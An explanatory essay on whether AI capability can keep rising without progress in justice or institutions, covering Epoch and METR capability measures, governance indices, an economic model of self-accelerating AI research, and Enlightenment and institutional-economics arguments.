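# Can AI capability make large gains without progress in justice or institutions?

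## What the question asks

Can artificial intelligence (AI) keep making large gains in capability without progress in justice or institutions? Economists, political scientists and researchers in AI governance disagree. Capability means what AI systems can do in tests, whether or not anyone uses them for it. Some writers hold that it can grow alone, given enough computing power, data and talent. Others hold that major inventions need free institutions. That idea goes back at least to the Enlightenment thinkers Turgot and Condorcet, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress*, believed that scientific discovery and political freedom reinforce each other. Still others care less about whether capability grows than about what it does and for whom, which they think institutions decide.

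Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same terms to mean different things. "Progress in AI" can mean higher test scores for models or cheaper visits to the doctor, and "institutions" can mean formal bodies such as a supreme court or social norms such as paying one's debts.

### Capability and its two common measures

Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. They learn little from a benchmark once the best systems solve nearly all of it, which often happens within a year or two. To track the frontier (the most capable systems at a given time) over a long period, they need a measure that stays useful longer than any one benchmark, and two such measures are widely used.

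The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into a single scale, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which is how sharply the benchmark separates models close to its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates all these quantities together from a large table of results, then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and the later GPT-5 at 150. Merging benchmarks helps because a single one can give the wrong idea of the pace of progress. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI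 are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model climbs from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures capability by how long tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. The length of each task is the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and for each model METR fits a curve of the chance of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

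People easily misread this number, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists many corrections. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long a model can work alone. When the model succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone who has the skills but lacks the background, like a freelancer on the first day of a job.

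Both scales are better at showing a trend than at placing a single model. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty, and METR (2026) asked readers to take that interval literally. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A steady doubling time also does not quite mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks which take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's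 horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore far easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The two measures agree fairly well. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, found that a model's score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. They concede that no single number really captures capability. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than their overall score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. METR has likewise found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work.

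Agreement between the measures is also less reassuring than it looks, because both rely heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is a METR update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of these, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A rising score is good evidence of growing skill at well-specified work, but much weaker evidence of improving judgement.

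### Institutions and justice

In *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, the economic historian Douglass North calls institutions "the rules of the game in a society". His Nobel lecture in economics, *Economic Performance through Time* (North, 1993), divides them into formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal rules such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. Organisations, such as AI companies, are the players. Patent law, scientists' custom of publishing their results, and judges' readiness to enforce contracts are institutions. In arguments about AI, "institutions" usually also includes the bodies that enforce the rules, such as courts and regulators.

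Rules shape which organisations form. North remarks that piratical organisations will come into existence where rules reward piracy, and firms where they reward production. He also thought that people with the bargaining power to make rules, or at least formal ones, make them to serve their own interests rather than everyone's. An institution can therefore do exactly what its makers wanted without being efficient or fair.

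Institutional quality is how far institutions are lawful, competent, accountable and open. Nobody can read it off a meter, and the best-known indices rely mostly on informed opinion. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 sources, among them surveys of households and firms and the assessments of experts, for more than 200 economies. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, list six dimensions:

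- voice and accountability
- political stability
- government effectiveness
- regulatory quality
- rule of law
- control of corruption

They don't add these scores together because they think a total would be too broad to interpret. Keeping the scores separate is useful here, because a state with an able civil service and no free elections can score high on effectiveness and low on voice, and the argument over whether unfree states can invent depends on such cases.

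Two other projects measure related qualities. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), hosted by the University of Gothenburg, asks several experts per country to rate features such as press freedom and judicial independence, then combines their answers into indices of democracy from 0 to 1. The World Justice Project, an American non-profit, uses household surveys and questionnaires for legal experts to score the rule of law on a similar scale. An orderly state with little democracy tends to look better on the World Justice Project's index than on V-Dem's, so the choice of index can determine what a writer concludes.

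Opinion is a useful source because it reflects the gap between a law on paper and what happens at the police station, and because corruption in particular leaves few documents. But ideology and recent events influence it, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn against using their indicators to attribute a change to any particular reform.

None of the six dimensions measures how a country divides its income. That is a matter of justice, meaning the fair distribution of benefits, burdens and power, and fair procedures for deciding on them. Iason Gabriel's *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI the theory of John Rawls, the most influential account of distributive justice in recent political philosophy. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest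 benefit of the least advantaged. He applied these principles to a society's "basic structure", its main political, legal and economic arrangements. Gabriel argues that AI is now part of that structure because algorithms help determine who gets parole, a loan or a welfare payment.

Procedural justice concerns how such decisions are made. When an agency uses an algorithm to allocate housing, people might make the distributive complaint that the wrong applicants go without, or the procedural complaint that nobody will explain a refusal or hear an appeal. Gabriel bases the procedural side on Rawls's demands that public institutions apply their rules impartially and that their grounds can withstand scrutiny. Either kind of fairness can exist without the other. A benevolent autocrat might distribute wealth quite evenly without consulting anybody, and an elected parliament can debate openly and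 still pass a tax that falls hardest on the poor.

### When a gain is non-marginal

The word "large" also needs a definition, and we can borrow one from economics. When governments use cost-benefit analysis to evaluate a road or a dam, they normally assume that the project is marginal, meaning too small to change relative prices or the economy's growth rate. Analysts can then add up the value of its output at existing prices. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, examined what goes wrong when this assumption fails.

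The simplest example is a one-time benefit. Suppose well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that each extra dollar matters less to a person who already has more, and a country's consumption rises from 100 to 110. The marginal method values all ten added units at what the first one is worth, which puts the gain in well-being at 10/100, or 0.1. The true gain is log(110) − log(100), or about 0.095, so the method overstates it by roughly 5 percent. The overstatement would be a negligible half a percent if consumption rose by 1, but 44 percent if it rose by 100 and so doubled.

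The Nam Theun II dam in Laos is one such project. It cost about a tenth of the country's yearly consumption to build. Dietz and Hepburn found that the marginal method could even get the sign wrong for a worldwide programme to cut carbon emissions. In one common setting, on two of the three growth paths they tried, it showed a loss where the full calculation showed a benefit.

Dietz and Hepburn set price changes aside to study total consumption. With AI, price changes matter at least as much. If one translator doubles the number of pages she translates in a day while all the others work as before, the price per page stays the same and her income doubles. But if every translator doubles their output, and customers will buy twice as many pages only when the price falls to a quarter of what it was, each translator earns half as much as before. An estimate that multiplied the hours saved by the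 old wage would have shown a large gain for all of them.

A non-marginal gain in AI, then, is one large enough to change wages, prices or the balance of power. The economists' definition leaves out the balance of power, but it belongs here because a capability can matter without a market. A state that alone could break into its rivals' networks would gain power even if it sold nothing. A capability still inside a laboratory counts as non-marginal if putting it to use would change wages, prices or the balance of power. Neither of the two capability measures is enough to establish that by itself. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and how often a model succeeded at it, and METR's staff could not explain why.

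### Four questions in one

When capability rises while justice or institutional quality stays flat or falls, the two have decoupled. Whether decoupling is possible depends on which of four things a person has in mind:

1. Can capability itself grow?
2. Can it spread into use by firms, governments and people, a process that economists call diffusion?
3. Can its gains reach most people?
4. Can its growth last without disaster?

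A laboratory could train a system that beats every rival on every benchmark and keep it in-house, so that capability grows without spreading. If the laboratory then sold the system to every bank and hospital in the country, its use would spread, but most people would be no better off if the profits went to a few thousand shareholders and wages stayed the same. A new government could then tax the profits and pay everyone a dividend, and ten years later somebody could use a descendant of the same system to start an epidemic. At each stage, an observer could correctly say that AI was making large gains under unchanged institutions, but nobody could predict from that what would happen next.

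A gap between AI capability and use already exists. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and goals that no program can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares horizons that forecasters extrapolate from index scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's measurements, which are meant to cover only a defined set of tasks. But anyone who infers economic change from a benchmark has to account for the difference between benchmark results and real work.

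The four questions are separate but not wholly independent. A capability must exist before it can spread, though old capabilities may keep spreading for decades after the frontier stops moving. Sharing the gains doesn't require wide use of the technology, since a state can tax the few firms that use it and distribute the money. A no to the question about sharing or the one about disaster might in time become a no to the question about capability, because people who get nothing from AI may vote to stop it, and a catastrophe could close the laboratories.

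### Level and change

Every leading AI laboratory operates among courts, capital markets and universities. Capability may depend on these institutions working at a certain level without depending on their improvement. For example, a person can accept that laboratories need courts that enforce contracts and still deny that the courts must get better for capability to keep rising.

Let Q be institutional quality and Q* the minimum that AI research needs. If capability grows whenever Q is above Q*, then a country well above Q* can let its institutions stagnate for years, or even decay somewhat, and its AI capability will keep growing. Capability would then be decoupled from institutional progress, even though it still depended on institutions. Evidence that capability rose sharply while institutions stagnated therefore does not show that laboratories could do without institutions.

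The claim about change becomes more serious if Q* rises with capability. Rules that suffice for a system that drafts letters may not suffice for one that can design a pathogen or run a company. If so, a fixed Q will eventually be too low, and institutions must improve just to remain adequate. Most arguments that AI needs better governance take this form, explicitly or implicitly, and it is strongest when the question is whether growth can last without disaster. Q* could conceivably fall instead, at least for growth in capability alone. Laboratories now depend on society for researchers, money and computing power. Under self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress would speed up with no growth in these outside inputs, and a laboratory would need less from the institutions that supply them.

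Economists usually express dependence of this kind as an elasticity, which is how many percent an output rises when an input rises by one percent. If 10 percent more researchers bring 4 percent faster progress, the elasticity is 0.4. This works for things counted from zero, such as researchers or dollars, but it works badly for institutional quality and AI capability. The World Bank's scale for institutions is anchored to fixed benchmark countries, and Epoch's scale for AI capability to two chosen models, so the meaning of "one percent better" on either depends on where its makers put the zero. No one can look up the elasticity of AI capability with respect to the rule of law, so any value used in a model is an assumption.

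Even detecting change takes some care. Until 2025, the World Bank's governance indicators held the world average constant from year to year, so they could show a country rising or falling only relative to others and could not show a worldwide decline. Jiang and colleagues removed that restriction and recalculated the series back to 1996. Studies that used the older figures can show how a country ranked, but they provide little evidence about whether governance as a whole improved.

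The answer also depends on whose institutions are meant. A few countries, mainly the United States and China, train the frontier systems, and a few more make the advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Capability growth depends mainly on conditions in those countries. A year of poor government in the United States or Taiwan might affect it even if a decline in the average quality of government across 200 economies might not. Diffusion and sharing depend on the institutions of each country that adopts the technology. The risk of disaster also depends on institutions between states, such as treaties and export controls, which are not included in national indexes.

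### What evidence would settle it

The claim that capability cannot make non-marginal gains unless institutions improve would be refuted by one clear case in which it made them while institutions stayed flat or got worse. For the case to be clear, the gain must be non-marginal as measured by wages, prices or power. The institutions must be those of the country that did the inventing, and any improvement in them must be within the index's margin of error. Delays also make cases harder to judge, because a university reform may take twenty years to produce an invention, and a boom under decaying institutions could be the result of earlier, better ones.

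Some writers claim that capability gains require institutions above a minimum level. A frontier gain would refute this if it happened in a country where courts, property rights and free inquiry all fell below that minimum, but not if it happened in a country whose courts were excellent but stagnant. Anyone testing the claim has to state the minimum beforehand, because otherwise they could explain any success by saying that the institutions were good enough. Another claim is that gains cannot be widely shared without progress in justice or institutions. A single country could refute it if a new technology strongly raised ordinary people's incomes there while laws and politics stayed the same. Many writers claim only that better institutions help, which no single case can refute. Testing that requires comparisons across many countries or periods, and the direction of causation is usually in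 doubt.

Whether AI capability can keep growing indefinitely without progress in justice or institutions is much harder to establish than whether it can do so for a time, because a serious risk can go years without causing a disaster. Suppose that AI under present institutions carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years would still be about 82 percent, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence of safety. Over fifty years, the chance would fall to about 36 percent. The last few years of AI progress can show that capability can advance faster than institutions, but they provide almost no evidence about whether this can continue indefinitely. Anyone who wants an answer has to argue from older technologies or from a theory of how the disaster would happen.

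## The case that capability can grow without better institutions

Developers build a more capable AI system from computing power, data, better algorithms, money and the work of a few thousand researchers. None of these requires the rest of society to become fairer or better governed. Rising inequality in a country doesn't reduce its chip factories' output, and a training run doesn't fail because a government has packed its supreme court. People who hold this view may care a great deal about institutions. They claim only that capability can keep making large gains even if institutions don't improve.

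The inputs to AI capability have certainly grown. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, developers spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. These factors multiply to 11.25, which the paper rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", a measure that treats doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the hardware. The trends have lasted a decade or more, through several changes of government in Washington, a pandemic and a trade war.

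However, chips, electricity and capital depend on working institutions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that laboratories fund their work largely with outside investment rather than revenue. An investor who hands over billions years before any profit relies on honest accounts and on courts that will enforce a shareholder's claim. A chip maker that builds a factory to fill a customer's order relies on contract law. These examples suggest that AI development needs institutions that work reasonably well, but not that it needs them to improve.

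The objection is harder to dismiss if spending keeps growing. Spending that multiplies by 2.5 each year grows almost a hundredfold in five years. If developers spent a hypothetical $100 billion on hardware this year, at that rate they would be spending nearly $10 trillion a year five years later, close to a tenth of what the world now produces annually. No capital market has supplied that much to one industry, and states might have to get better at planning, borrowing and settling land disputes before any could. Even growth in capability alone could therefore come to require better institutions.

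Progress could continue even if spending stopped growing. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give, better hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. But their rate for algorithms comes from a period when laboratories were roughly tripling both their staff and their computing power each year. Whether that improvement would continue without such growth depends on how much of the research AI can do itself.

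### When AI progress feeds itself

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and eight co-authors model this in stages. They begin with algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the computing needed to train a system to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, training a language model to match GPT-2 took 1/700 as much computing in 2026 as it did in 2019, when GPT-2 was released.

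The efficiency researchers have already achieved affects how quickly they find further improvements. It can speed them up, because they can run more experiments on the same chips, or slow them down, because they have already used the easy ideas. The elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, for a fixed number of researchers, measures the net effect.

The critical value of the elasticity is one because the growth rate of efficiency is the rate of new improvements divided by existing efficiency. When efficiency is one percent higher, growth stays steady if improvements arrive one percent faster, speeds up if they arrive 1.2 percent faster, and slows down if they arrive only 0.6 percent faster. Economists have found elasticities well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which is why those industries need ever more researchers to keep growing at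 the same pace.

Cunningham and colleagues then add AI capability. Greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find further improvements. Efficiency now affects new improvements both directly and through capability, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds the two effects:

ε(improvements, efficiency) + ε(improvements, capability) × ε(capability, efficiency) > 1

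Each ε is an elasticity, written with the output first and the input second. The last two are multiplied because the effect passes through two steps. If one percent more efficiency raises capability by 0.5 percent, and one percent more capability brings 0.8 percent more improvements, the loop through capability adds 0.4 percent more improvements.

The following table uses invented numbers. In both cases, efficiency initially grows at 100 percent a year, and the supply of researchers and chips stays constant.

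| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ε(improvements, efficiency) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ε(capability, efficiency) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ε(improvements, capability) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |
| Growth rate after efficiency doubles once | 87 percent a year | 115 percent a year |
| Growth rate after efficiency doubles ten times | 25 percent a year | 400 percent a year |

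The two cases differ only in how much AI helps with research, yet after ten doublings one is growing sixteen times as fast as the other. Even below the threshold, efficiency never stops growing, and it can keep up its pace if somebody keeps adding researchers and chips, as investors have done so far. The case for decoupling therefore doesn't depend on self-sustaining acceleration, though acceleration would make the laboratories less dependent on outside institutions.

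Progress could also fall back below the threshold after crossing it, because elasticities can fall. AI may lack the judgement for some parts of research, which would make people the bottleneck, or it may produce ideas faster than the available chips can test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent.

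The gains from improving one part of the work can also run out. Suppose that training involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient but can't improve the other. Training still needs about half as much computing as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt".

The last stage of the model adds the economy. More capable AI earns its developer more money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop depends on customers, banks, power companies and planning offices, so bad government could interrupt it more easily than the loop inside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues accept that politics could stop a technically possible acceleration. They mention local opposition to data centres and the reaction to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, from the Trump administration,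 which had previously mostly left the industry alone. They add that even minor obstacles to selling AI would slow progress if it still depends on computing power.

### How near the threshold is

To put real numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product:

return to research × ε(research effort, capability) × ε(capability, efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. The calculation assumes that both have tripled each year, which makes the return about 1. It uses 6.5 for ε(capability, efficiency), which means that one percent more effective compute adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nobody has measured well how much each extra point raises research effort. To meet the condition, this remaining term would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point would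 have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 percent more productive.

For comparison, they roughly estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. A little over a year later, Anthropic's own staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 percent a point, compounded. At 15 percent a point, the same increase in score would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

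Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not been sustaining its own acceleration, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. A doubling over 16 points would be a gain of only about 4 percent per point.

But the 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent estimate. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who devised the Epoch index, put the yearly gain at about sixfold, which lowers the threshold to about 9 percent, the same as the estimate. A more recent figure of tenfold would lower it to about 7 percent. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its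 research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

So we can't tell with any confidence from the calibration which side of the threshold AI is on. Cunningham and colleagues have stronger support for their claim that the value of each extra point is rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which could do useful research.

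### Reports from inside the laboratories

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

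METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less, predicting a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

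The doubling is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration convincing, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of METR's case.

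Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, but others at METR disagree.

Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as capabilities advancing, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The company told investors that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

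Even a doubling that AI caused would not prove that the acceleration sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding researchers and chips.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing and organisational investment.

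A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, as The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports. The two statements are in tension but don't quite contradict each other. Kavukcuoglu was describing AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could do a lot of that work while the pace stays the same, for example if each further improvement is harder to find.

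The laboratories also depend less on outside institutions when progress comes from algorithms rather than chips, because a better algorithm doesn't require a new power station or building permit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent gains have come mainly from algorithms. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had generally estimated.

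Algorithmic improvements help less than they might seem to, because researchers need a lot of computing power to find and test them. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some algorithmic improvements also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further has no effect unless compute also increases.

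### Narrow and broad capability

AI progress could become self-accelerating without much effect on the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research for the acceleration to continue. AI might become far better than people at optimising code while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grew slowly, perhaps because good data on such work are scarce.

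They consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and the evidence so far fits that view. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. It found no such change on WeirdML, though it had too little data to rule one out. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's own staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

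A narrow gain can still be more than marginal. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and drafted patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with ordinary access to a computer gain more control over it. Whoever finds such flaws first can repair or exploit them, so the capability affects the balance of power even if no company earns anything from it. The case that capability can grow without better institutions is therefore strongest where AI's work is easy to check, and in those areas AI may affect security long before it affects wages.

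Cunningham and colleagues also expect regulators, legislatures and courts to lag behind a rapid acceleration. A political elite that suddenly gained power from AI could also capture these institutions. The paper lists the lag as a consequence of acceleration rather than an obstacle to it, and in its model the research loop can run even if institutions fall behind.

### The record since 2023

By METR's measure, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about four minutes when it came out in March 2023. Using a newer and harder set of tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached as much as 27 hours in November 2026, about 400 times longer. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

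Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch index, according to Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026, compared with 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. If 6.5 is the right elasticity, that 44-point rise is equivalent to using nearly 900 times as much effective compute. Individual scores are not fully settled, but a three-point correction like the one to GPT-6 Astra's score would make little difference to a rise of that size. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the model 166 points and the newsletter gives it 169, probably because Epoch recalculates scores as new results come in.

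Governance did not improve as AI capability grew. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2025*, which covers the years up to 2024, found that the level of democracy for the average person in the world had fallen back to its 1985 level. It counted 45 countries becoming more autocratic and 19 becoming more democratic. The World Justice Project's *Rule of Law Index 2025* found that the rule of law had weakened in 68 percent of countries in a year. On the index's scale from 0 to 1, the United States fell from about 0.70 in the 2023 edition to about 0.68, while China stayed a little below 0.5.

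China's results on the World Bank's governance indicators are mixed. By 2023 it ranked in the bottom tenth of countries for voice and accountability, as it had for years, but well into the upper half for government effectiveness, clearly higher than a decade earlier. Anyone who thinks that an able bureaucracy is the institution that matters could say that Chinese AI advanced alongside institutional progress. The United States is a clearer example of capability growing without measured improvement in institutions. It trained most of the leading models, and their capability rose enormously while the country's score for the rule of law stayed flat or drifted downwards.

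The case still has weaknesses. Neither the V-Dem nor the World Justice Project report covers 2026, when capability seems to have grown fastest. The indices are also too general to register the AI-specific laws that several governments passed in these years. A more serious problem is that changes in institutions may take years to affect AI. The people who built the models of 2026 mostly trained at universities that had been good for decades, and they worked in companies whose investors had long trusted American courts. If those institutions are decaying, the effect on AI might not appear until the 2030s or later.

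American courts, universities and capital markets also remained among the strongest in the world throughout, so the United States may have stayed far above any minimum that AI research requires. China scores much lower on freedom and the rule of law, so it is a better test of where that minimum lies.

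## The case that major inventions need free institutions

Many economists and historians hold that people may copy major inventions but will rarely make them where rulers can seize what people build, protect old firms from new ones or silence critics. If they are right, AI capability depends on political freedom more than one would expect from a list of its inputs.

### Turgot and Condorcet

Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot, later finance minister to Louis XVI, made this argument in 1750, when he was 23. In *Notes on Universal History*, he wrote that genius is spread through the human race like gold through a mine, so a society that educates more people will find more great minds. The playwright Corneille, for example, would never have developed his genius if he had spent his life ploughing. Turgot argued that such talent depends on circumstances to develop, and that despotism suppresses it because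 a ruler who governs by force has no use for argument. In his view, despotism keeps people ignorant, and their ignorance helps keep despotism in place.

Patronage could do similar harm. In a lecture at the Sorbonne that year, *On the Successive Advances of the Human Mind*, Turgot said that China's emperors had helped keep the sciences mediocre by regulating studies so carefully.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician inspired by Turgot, planned *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* after a revolutionary faction had outlawed him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called free institutions the native environment of scientific discovery, and both men expected growing knowledge to advance freedom in turn. Condorcet recognized that Arab scholars were an awkward case for this view, because they had revived Greek science and added to it while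 living under despotism. He replied that the sciences had been free there even though the people were not, and that the period of progress was brief. This reply weakens his case considerably, since it allows that a country might make discoveries by freeing only its scientists. He also thought printing had made censorship nearly hopeless, because a single free corner of the earth could supply everyone with books. If so, one free country might sustain research in many unfree ones.

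Neither man's argument shows that invention needs justice, and Turgot came close to denying that it does. He thought that if reason and justice had ruled in early times, nobody would have made conquests, and humanity would have stayed in small, separate nations with few ideas to exchange. In his view, ambition and war spread knowledge by mixing peoples together. He argued that progress requires liberty, but a society can have a good deal of liberty and still be very unequal.

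### How power could stop invention

Modern economists make the argument in terms of incentives. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), call institutions "inclusive" if they secure property, apply the law impartially and let most people enter trades and politics. "Extractive" institutions let a small group take wealth from everyone else. Extractive states can grow for a time by ordering workers and capital into more productive uses, but Acemoglu and Robinson expect this growth to end because it doesn't produce continual innovation. They and others have proposed several mechanisms by which institutions affect innovation, and these have different implications for AI laboratories.

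When a king can seize fortunes and default on loans, few people invest or lend. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast, describes how England solved this problem. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could no longer raise taxes or suspend laws without Parliament, so lenders began to believe its promises. The government paid 14 percent interest on loans in the early 1690s and 3 percent by the 1730s, although it was borrowing far more. North and Weingast argue that the same limits on the Crown made private property safer and helped private capital markets grow.

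If this argument holds for AI, private investors will put their money where governments can't easily take the proceeds. A government that began to threaten laboratories would probably lose investment in chip factories and power stations first, because these take years to build and longer to pay for themselves, while a training run is over in months. The argument applies much less to a laboratory that the state pays for.

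Established interests may also block inventions that threaten them. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 growth model, an inventor earns monopoly profits until the next invention destroys them, a process economists call creative destruction. Whoever profits from the last invention therefore has a reason to obstruct the next one. As a minister, Turgot faced opposition from such interests. Nisbet (1975), in *Turgot and the Contexts of Progress*, recounts that Turgot's 1776 edicts abolished the guilds, which controlled entry to many trades, and freed the grain trade, and that he had powerful enemies, chiefly in the Parlement of Paris. The king dismissed him that year, and Turgot's successors soon restored the guilds.

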